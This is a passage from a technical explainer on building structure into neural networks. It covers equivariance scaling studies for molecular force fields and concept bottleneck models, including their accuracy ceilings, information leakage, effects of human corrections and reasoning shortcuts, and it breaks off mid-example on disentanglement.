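Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated objects that fall and collide. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a transformer with built-in symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections. With practically unlimited data, the lowest error each could reach on a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations was

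$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

Across budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, the standard network's error was about twice the equivariant network's. The ratio falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 on these curves, but the exponents are uncertain enough that it may be roughly constant, as the regression formula gives for a true restriction.

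When Brehmer and colleagues limited the training data, the equivariant network's advantage over the standard network grew. Data augmentation closed this gap, provided the standard network trained on the data for thousands of epochs.

The comparison favours the equivariant network in one respect, because it counts operations rather than training time. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. The largest compute budget was also about a millionth of what the biggest language models used at the time. The "standard" transformer had some built-in knowledge too. Like the equivariant network, it ignored the order in which it received the parts of an object and kept each object rigid. Enforcing rigidity had substantially improved performance in early trials.

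In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) later found that built-in symmetry gave an advantage that grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. For each kind, the error fell as a power of the computation used, and the power was larger for networks that treated symmetry more elaborately.

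| Network | How it handles rotations | Exponent | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.40 | 40% |

The regression formula doesn't predict this, because a true restriction reduces the error in that formula by a fixed factor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say the field needs a theory to explain it. When they also penalized the basic network for breaking the symmetry, its exponent for computation stayed the same.

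These networks differ in more than their symmetry, so the table doesn't show that symmetry explains the whole trend. However, raising the order of the rotating quantities from 2 to 4 within eSEN also improved the exponent, which supports the paper's interpretation. The study was small by industrial standards, with every model fitting on a single graphics processor.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its network, PET, is a transformer that treats the links between neighbouring atoms as its units and has no built-in rotational symmetry. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 on a test of identifying stable materials, practically level with eSEN's 0.925. On a set of drug-like molecules and other small compounds, a smaller version had lower energy errors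 than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. It made three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, so the total was probably similar.

Bigi and colleagues also estimate how many transformed copies of each example a network would need to learn a symmetry from data. Mirror inversion needs two and rotation about 20,000, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Translation would need about a million copies even in a small repeating cell. If an atom has 30 neighbours, learning that their order doesn't matter would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits. PET therefore has the symmetries for translation and neighbour order built in, and learns only rotation and inversion. For the materials test, the researchers also averaged the trained model's predictions over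 a grid of rotations, which restored most of the missing symmetry.

The two molecular studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast modest networks improve. Bigi and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show which kind would do better with ten times the computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also used a basic message-passing network as their unrestricted model because transformers were unstable in their experiments. Some of that network's slow improvement may therefore come from its weak design rather than from the missing symmetry.

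Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) report in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that built-in rotational symmetry helps most with small datasets, and that its benefit often disappears when the networks compared have equal numbers of parameters. They consider its value at extreme scale an open question. The laboratory that develops PET has produced much of the recent evidence for unrestricted networks and has also questioned other common assumptions in the field. Bigi, Domina and colleagues (2026) examine one in *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning*, the assumption that adding up contributions from pairs, triplets and larger groups of atoms approximates a molecule's energy well.

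Even a true restriction can become false when designers simplify it to reduce computation. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings by quantities of increasing angular order, which capture finer and finer variation with direction. Higher orders require much more computation, so designers usually stop at 4 or below and multiply low-order quantities together to get higher ones. But in perfectly octahedral surroundings every quantity from order 1 to order 3 is zero, so a network that stops at 3 can't get nonzero higher-order quantities by multiplying them.

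Abbott and colleagues trained equivariant networks on one slightly disturbed gold crystal, whose atoms have nearly octahedral surroundings, and tested them on 99 others. The networks predicted new crystals well for angular orders within their cutoff. For orders above it, where they had to rely on products, they fitted the training crystal but often did no better on new ones than predicting zero. Even a small network succeeded when its cutoff was high enough, so the symmetry itself did not cause the failures.

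Even networks without built-in restrictions learn to ignore some transformations more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes after various transformations. It learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of size from relatively few transformed copies, but struggled with transformations that distort angles, even with many copies. For rotations, the network already has a suitable operation available, because a transformer compares points by taking dot products of their coordinates, and rotating both points leaves their dot product unchanged.

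Symmetry is therefore close to the best case for built-in structure. Physicists know the rule exactly, and it applies to every example, yet researchers still disagree about whether the benefits of building it in outweigh the drawbacks at large scale. A designer's list of concepts, by contrast, may be wrong or incomplete.

### The concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model applies this kind of restriction in its strictest form. The final prediction depends on the input only through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

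$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The function $g$ turns the input $x$, such as a photograph, into one value per concept, and $f$ turns those values into the prediction $\hat{y}$. Each training example $i$ has a correct answer $y_i$ and a set of concept labels $c_i$. $L_C$ measures the error in the concept values, and $L_Y$ measures the error in the prediction.

In independent training, each stage learns from the correct labels without reference to the other:

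$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training produces $\hat{g}$ in the same way but trains $f$ on its predictions, so that $f$ can adapt to concepts that $\hat{g}$ often gets wrong:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i)$$

Joint training adjusts both stages together:

$$(\hat{f}, \hat{g}) = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \big]$$

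The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model can use the concept values for anything that improves the final answer, and it becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two kinds of image. For photographs of birds from 200 species, the concepts were features such as wing colour and beak shape. For knee X-rays, the model graded the severity of arthritis from clinical signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

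| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade (root mean square) | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottlenecks comparable to ordinary networks. That is fair for the X-rays, where all three bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network. On the birds, the jointly trained bottleneck made about one-seventh more errors than the ordinary network, and the other two made over a third more. The bottlenecks also had the advantage of training on concept labels that the ordinary network never received.

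The X-ray result makes sense if the concepts contain nearly everything that matters for the grade. Doctors assess arthritis by looking for these same signs, so restricting the network to them loses little information, and the concept labels help the network find them. But bird species weren't defined by a list of features compiled for a dataset, so such a list may leave out some of what distinguishes one species from another.

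### The ceiling set by an incomplete list

An incomplete concept list puts a limit on accuracy that doesn't depend on the network or the amount of data. Suppose the final stage receives only the true concept values, written as a vector $c$. It has to give the same answer to every input with that vector. If it answers $f(c)$, it is right with probability $p(y = f(c) \mid c)$, which can't exceed the probability of the most common answer for that vector. Averaging over all the vectors gives

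$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c p(c)\, p(y = f(c) \mid c) \;\le\; \sum_c p(c) \max_y p(y \mid c)$$

A model that always picks the most common answer reaches this limit exactly.

Take four equally common bird species and two yes-or-no concepts.

| Species | Red wings | Hooked beak |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | no |
| D | no | no |

The vectors for A and B each occur a quarter of the time and identify the species with certainty. The remaining vector occurs half the time and fits C and D equally well, so any answer is right only half the time. The ceiling is

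$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

Adding a third concept that separates species C and D, such as a striped tail that only D has, gives every species its own vector and raises the maximum accuracy to 100 per cent. Adding "has feathers" would not raise it, because all the birds have feathers. If only nine in ten birds of species D had the stripe and one in ten of species C did, the maximum would be 95 per cent.

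Overall accuracy can be high even when the list lacks an important concept. Suppose that C makes up 45 per cent of the birds and D only 5 per cent. With the original two concepts, the highest possible accuracy is 95 per cent, but the model that achieves it calls every D a C. If D were a rare disease that the model was meant to detect, it would miss every case.

In the regression formula, the accuracy lost to the ceiling is part of $\delta^2$. A complete concept set loses no accuracy this way, because two inputs with the same concept vector never differ in anything relevant to the answer. Real bottlenecks can also fall below the ceiling by predicting the concepts wrongly, which more data or a better network may correct.

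The ceiling can also be used to test whether a bottleneck restricts the model. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compares models that have only one concept each with a predictor that receives the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor, but joint models did far better, which was possible only because extra information about the answer leaked through the bottleneck.

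### How the gap has changed

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training best preserves the concepts' human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the final stage learns from perfect labels and then has to work with imperfect predictions. In the bird results, though, independent and sequential training performed almost equally well, so this mismatch can't explain most of the gap there.

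Other researchers have reduced the gap by finding more concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, had a language model propose concepts for classifying text, and report accuracy competitive with ordinary classifiers and sometimes better. Sorting text into a few categories suits this approach because a modest list of concepts can cover what separates a good review from a bad one.

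Another approach extracts the concepts from a network that has already learned the task or a similar one. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite CLIP's vectors as sums of a few features, named each feature after the word whose CLIP vector was closest to it, and used the features to classify images. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of a classifier that used CLIP's vectors directly.

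The ceiling formula explains why this works so well. If the features reproduce nearly all of the original vector, two images with the same features already had nearly the same CLIP vector, so the new bottleneck can lose little accuracy. However, the word nearest to a feature may describe it badly, and accuracy on ImageNet won't reveal this.

These small gaps do little to weaken Hewitt's claim about concepts chosen in advance. The image models had learned their distinctions in training before anyone named them. Guide Labs' language models had named concepts before training, but they also had unnamed components, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well named concepts would do alone.

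### Rudin's argument and where it holds

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the idea that interpretable models are generally less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests.

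One of her examples is predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A computer-generated set of rules predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that can use more than 130 pieces of information.

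Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. For many datasets, a large number of quite different models predict almost equally well. If that set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains one that people can understand, though Rudin accepts that finding it can take more effort and expertise than training an ordinary network.

The regression formula suggests that the set will be large when the data are noisy and limited. Rearrest depends on events that no record contains, so the noise is high, and a few thousand cases are too few to tell many models apart. A rule that leaves out some weak influences loses little accuracy. With abundant data and little noise, small differences between models become visible and fewer models tie for best.

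Stockfish shows that meaningful inputs aren't enough for a hand-written model to match a learned one. A chess position is as well structured as any table, and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation used concepts that players understand, but its learned evaluation ended up about 250 rating points stronger. Rudin's argument is strongest for limited tabular data with noisy outcomes, as in much of medicine and criminal justice.

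Photographs, sound and text are harder, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and the model has to construct its own concepts. For images, Rudin recommends networks with an interpretable structure, such as ones that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. The designer builds in the comparison, and the network learns which parts to compare. This approach is much closer to Hewitt's proposal than to a concept list.

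## Why named concepts can fail as controls

Hewitt argues against listing concepts in advance partly because it loses accuracy. He also warns that a named concept may not give control, because the model can learn to use it in a way nobody predicted. In concept bottleneck models, the best-studied cause of this failure is leakage, where a concept's value also carries information about other things. A person who corrects the value then overwrites that information too.

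### Leakage in the four-bird example

Take the four equally common bird species again, where the true values of red wings and hooked beak can't separate C from D and so limit accuracy to 75 per cent. Suppose the list also includes "has feathers", which is true of every bird and leaves that ceiling unchanged. But most bottleneck models pass on scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and training could produce scores like these:

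| Species | Red wings | Hooked beak | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Anyone who checks these scores will find no mistakes, since a score above 0.5 counts as a yes and all the birds do have feathers. But the output stage can use the small difference between the scores for C and D. When a bird has neither red wings nor a hooked beak, the output stage answers C if the feather score is below 0.85 and D if it is above, so the model is now right every time.

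Suppose a person sees that a bird of species C has feathers and corrects its feather score from 0.8 to the true value, 1.0. The new score is above 0.85, so the model's answer changes from C, which was correct, to D. If the person corrects the feather score of every bird, the model still classifies A, B and D correctly but labels every C as D, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent, the most that the true concepts allow.

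Joint training, which adjusts the concept stage and the output stage together, favors scores like these. The usual loss for such labels is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right value. A model that can't tell C from D gives each a probability of one half, so its output loss is $\ln 2$ on half the birds, or about 0.35 on average. The two low feather scores add $(-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.9)/4$, or about 0.08, to the average concept loss. Joint training multiplies the concept loss by $\lambda$, so the leak lowers the total loss when $\lambda$ is below about 4. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for birds and 1 for knee X-rays, the same values as Koh and colleagues.

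*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using a list of concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If training leads the model to store signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade also alters that information. The recommendation may then change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

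### Two definitions

Researchers define leakage by information or by accuracy. The mutual information $I(U;V)$ is how much knowing $V$ reduces uncertainty about $U$. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's value for it, and $Y$ the right answer. Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage:

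$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

The model's value carries extra information about the answer on the left, and about another concept on the right. Picking one of four species takes two bits of information. The true value of "has feathers" supplies none, but the feather score supplies 1.5 bits because it identifies C and D and narrows the other birds to A or B. The score also reveals whether a bird has red wings, so it leaks both kinds of information.

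Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use accuracy instead. They define leakage as the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling},\ 0)$$

For the birds, $\Lambda$ is 25 percentage points. $\Lambda$ is easier to measure than mutual information, which researchers have to estimate when the scores are continuous. However, if the concept list is complete, the ceiling is 100 per cent, so $\Lambda$ is zero whatever the scores contain.

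Parisini and colleagues built an example of leakage that $\Lambda$ would not detect. The answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present, and both concepts are on the model's list. When training gave the concept labels little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept. An incomplete list is therefore only one cause of leakage. The others they identify are too little weight on the concept labels, concept representations with room for extra information, and an output stage whose form doesn't fit the real relation between concepts and answer.

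### The first experiments

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept stage first, without the task, isn't enough to fix the problem created by the reward in joint training. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always no and gave no help with the task. An output stage trained on the finished concept scores was right 69 per cent of the time, when it should have been right half the time.

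The concept stage had learned to give every picture a low score, but the scores still varied. A score depends on where a picture lies relative to the boundary between yes and no, so it also indicates roughly where the picture lies among all the others. The scores for "is a 4" correlated with the main direction in which the pictures vary (−0.72), and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Nothing rewarded the concept stage for passing on this information, which was a by-product of using a continuous score.

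In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The concept list covered the signs of only two numbers. They measured each model by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. A predictor given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, at 0.75 on the same measure.

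Giving the model a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the value didn't reliably represent that concept from one training run to the next. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't solve it either, because one of two uncorrelated quantities can still determine the other. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

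In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, jointly trained models with only one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 grades on the knee X-rays, hardly worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten signs. Predictions from the true value of a single sign had larger errors, between 0.59 and 0.80. The other nine signs were nearly redundant for the joint models, because the models' value for almost any one sign could carry the information the output stage needed.

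### Remedies and what they cost

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise any other information it contains. In the worst case, a value could encode the whole photograph and still meet the objective.

Their remedy adds the missing penalty. For each concept $j$, it compares the model's value $z_j$ with a target that depends only on the concept's label, in outline

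$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

where the target $t$ is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model also adds random noise to each value. In the bird example, the penalty would pull the feather values of C and D towards the same target, and the noise would drown most of the remaining difference.

To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left relevant factors off the concept lists. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about those factors that the model's values removed, beyond what the true concepts could explain. They used five image datasets. MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects that vary in a few known ways, CIFAR-10 contains small everyday photographs, and the other two show birds and other animals.

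| Images | Leaked information: standard bottleneck | Leaked information: strongest penalty | Accuracy: standard bottleneck | Accuracy: strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

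The criticism of the standard bottleneck is justified. On the bird dataset, it kept as much information about the missing factors as an ordinary network did, 3.8 per cent in both cases. On the two datasets of simple objects, it even kept information about factors irrelevant to both the concepts and the task. The penalty removed that information at every strength.

The remedy is less convincing. It removed all the leaked information only on the simple objects, where it also made the classifier useless, and it removed almost none on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues say the fall in accuracy should not count against the method, since it means predictions rely less on leaked information. That is fair if the goal is to test for leakage, but few people would choose to use the resulting model.

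Their measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the values held only 2.5 per cent of the information about the missing factors, yet the model classified every shape correctly. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts classified about 30 per cent correctly. The values must have carried the shape itself, which the measure doesn't count because shape was what the model had to predict, not one of the missing factors.

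Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the output stage is a cruder remedy. It would end the leak in the bird example, because C and D would both score 1 for feathers. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding cut accuracy to near 50 per cent, as it should, on artificial tasks whose concepts had no connection with the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that the leak can return when the list of concepts is long. Each yes-or-no concept divides the pictures into two groups, and even a modest number of random divisions can reveal a good deal about where a picture lies. High accuracy then doesn't prove that the concepts are relevant.

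A designer can also block connections between concepts and classes that a person would not make. Kalampalikis and colleagues classified small pictures of clothing into ten types, using a list of broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a model using only the true concepts can reach an accuracy of only 60 per cent. A standard bottleneck reached 91 per cent. They also built a version in which the prediction for each type uses only the concepts that a person would use for it, so that "T-shirt" depends only on "tops". Its accuracy was 57 per cent, with no leakage by their measure.

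Leakage is still possible with the blocked connections, because the score for "tops" could differ slightly between T-shirts and shirts, as the feather score does between C and D. The trained models in these experiments didn't leak information this way. But this remedy, like the others, lost the accuracy that leakage had supplied.

### Right values from the wrong evidence

Even without leakage, a concept can fail as a control if the model predicts it from the wrong part of the input. Researchers look for this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" didn't pick out the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had nearly the same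 map. In one model, the maps for brown upper parts, a striped breast and a short bill looked alike.

The problem may lie in the labels. In the version of the bird data that these studies used, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if a branch hides the legs. A network can then do well by recognising the species and reporting the leg colour that goes with it. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues for this reason that tests on such data can't show whether bottlenecks can use the right evidence, and that researchers should also run tests with labels that describe each picture. The saliency maps are also uncertain evidence, because existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* itself cautions.

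If the problem is real, it affects control differently from leakage. Suppose a model infers leg colour from the species, and a bird with unusual legs turns up. The model will confidently predict the usual colour, which is wrong. A person who notices can still correct the value, and the correction may work as intended, because the model's error is in inferring the concept rather than using it. But the concept won't help someone who relies on it to detect unusual legs.

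### Reasoning shortcuts

Neurosymbolic systems have a stricter output stage than bottleneck models. A network predicts concepts, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. The designer controls exactly how the concepts are used, but often supplies few or no concept labels and expects the network to learn what each concept means from the rules and the correct answers.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains how this goes wrong with handwritten digits. The network reads two digits and a rule adds them. Suppose the training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and write $\alpha(d)$ for what the network reads when it sees the digit $d$. Training requires only that

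$$\alpha(4) + \alpha(5) = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(3) + \alpha(2) = 5$$

A network that mistakes 4 for 5, 2 for 3, and vice versa will read 3 + 4 as 2 + 5 and still answer 7. This is called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives accurate answers that obey the rules but uses concepts with unintended meanings. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) gives the general condition for these shortcuts, which is that the rules allow a model to deduce the right answer from the wrong concepts.

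Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. The network with swapped digits has already reached such an optimum, so longer training or more examples of the same two sums won't help. The rule is correct and the data contain no errors. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such cases to symmetries in the rules, where two concepts can be swapped without violating any rule. The right extra example breaks the symmetry. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 forces $\alpha(4) = 4$, and the sum 4 + 5 = 9 then forces $\alpha(5) = 5$.

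*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy a rule trivially, without learning the concepts in it. For example, a network that never predicts a hooked beak always satisfies the rule "if a bird has a hooked beak, it eats meat."

The swapped digits cause a problem for anyone who wants to use the concepts as controls. Given a 4 and a 5, the network classifies them as 5 and 4 and outputs 9. If a person corrects the first digit to 4, the network outputs 4 + 4 = 8, so a true correction makes a right answer wrong. Correcting the second digit as well restores the 9. This happens even though no value contains hidden information, because the two errors had cancelled out and correcting only one lets the other change the sum.

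### When corrections help

Correcting named concepts helps a great deal under good conditions. On the knee X-rays, where the list is nearly complete, replacing all ten predicted signs with their true values, as a doctor correcting every sign would, cut the independently trained model's typical error by nearly two-thirds, from 0.44 grades to 0.16.

The opposite happened with the clothing pictures. The standard bottleneck's accuracy started at 91 per cent and fell as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more concepts, until it reached the 60 per cent that the true concepts allow. Each correction replaced a score that helped to separate shirts from T-shirts with one that didn't.

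Correcting a concept's value can make a model less accurate even when the list of concepts is complete. The true values of 112 bird concepts identify every species, yet Kalampalikis and colleagues found that some corrections lowered the standard bottleneck's accuracy. Part of the difficulty may be choosing what number to enter. Many models score concepts on an unlimited scale, where certainty corresponds to infinity, so researchers usually enter the 5th or 95th percentile of the values the model normally produces. Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the values are distributed for birds that do or don't have the concept. Their method avoids the problem by fixing a target for each concept in advance.

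In their tests on CIFAR-10 and the bird pictures, the standard bottleneck's error could rise when they corrected many concepts. Their own models improved more, and the weak and medium penalties worked best when they corrected only some of the concepts. On the animal pictures, where every model leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all methods. This fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that their leakage scores predict how differently models respond to corrections.

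### The 2026 dispute over leakage

If removing leakage lowers accuracy this much, a designer might prefer to keep it and make it harmless, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recommends. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to identify in advance every concept a task will need, so most real lists are incomplete. On the bird photographs with a list of 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck without leakage was right 48 per cent of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values was right 73 per cent of the time.

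Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that most claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable, because the critics have no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. The leaky model did well by the usual measures, predicting the concepts almost as accurately as the bottleneck without leakage. The two models also shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two separately trained copies of the bottleneck without leakage.

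That comparison is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the leaky model's answers, because both models have the same list, so the extra 25 points of accuracy must come from something other than the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful. The charge of vagueness also doesn't apply to every complaint, since anyone can test whether a true correction makes the answer better or worse.

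Espinosa Zarlenga's answer to that complaint is "benign leakage". The model should keep the missing information, but not in the part of the representation that a correction overwrites. In the bird example, it would store the difference between C and D in a separate, unlabelled value. Correcting the feather score would then do no damage. To encourage this, training adds the error the model makes after someone has replaced all its concept values with the true ones:

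$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(y, f(c, z)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ contains the true concept values, $z$ contains the unlabelled ones, and $L$ measures the error in the prediction $f(c,z)$. When every feather score is 1.0, the model can distinguish C from D only through $z$. Corrections had barely affected several leaky models, or had made them worse. After training with this term, those models improved when corrected, and the term did not reduce their accuracy.

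However, people rarely correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they correct only some. The paper revises the June proposal, and Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author of both.

The paper first proves that a model can come as close as you like to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage and still respond badly to a correction. Suppose the right answer is a number that adds 1 for red wings and $b$ for a striped tail, and only red wings are on the concept list. The unlabelled value records whether the stripe and the model's red-wings value agree, rather than the stripe itself. The output stage then works out the stripe from the two values together.

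If the red-wings value is wrong, the answer is off by 1, because the output stage still gets the stripe right. If a person then corrects the red-wings value, the unlabelled value stays the same, so the output stage gets the stripe wrong and the answer is off by $b$. If the red-wings value is wrong with probability $p$, correcting these errors raises the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2 p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 10$, it rises from 0.01 to 1.

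No one would design such a code, and the proof doesn't show that training produces one. The June paper had also said that its conditions describe only the representation and can't guarantee good responses, which depend on the output stage too. So the proof rules out a stronger claim than Espinosa Zarlenga had made, and the experiments matter more than the proof.

Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, with an unlabelled channel for the rest. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Without the extra training term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the loss was at some stage higher than with no corrections. Corrections did more harm when the list left out more of the relevant information.

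A proposed extra training term penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Adding it cut the share of correction orders that included a harmful step to 51.4 per cent, and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78 per cent.

The 91.2 per cent sounds worse than it is because it includes any increase in loss, however small, and an increase of 0.0054 may not change a single answer. But the loss is an average over all the test pictures, so a correction that counts as safe may help most birds and still make the answer wrong for a few. A doctor who corrects a concept for one patient needs to know how the correction affects that patient, and neither figure shows this.

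Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections do harm when they produce combinations of values that the output stage was not trained on. An unlabelled value that fitted the model's mistaken concept may not fit the corrected one. The same can happen with a complete list if someone corrects only one of two related concepts, as with the swapped digits. Training on partly corrected examples exposes the output stage to such combinations, which would explain why the new term helps.

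The evidence supports Hewitt's warning that a named concept may not give control, though careful training makes the harm smaller and less common. Refuting him would take a record of corrections that worked on unfamiliar inputs, but these tests used pictures from the same collections as the training data. The tests also corrected concepts in random order, whereas a user would start with the concepts that look wrong or seem most important. Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work.

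## Why training alone does not produce separate controls

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on unlabelled data can't guarantee a disentangled representation without further assumptions. In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor of the data, such as size, colour or shape, changes only one number. With such a representation, a designer could label the numbers after training instead of relying on concepts named in advance, which can fail as controls.

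### Two factors, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a program draws squares from two independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness, each measured from its average. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

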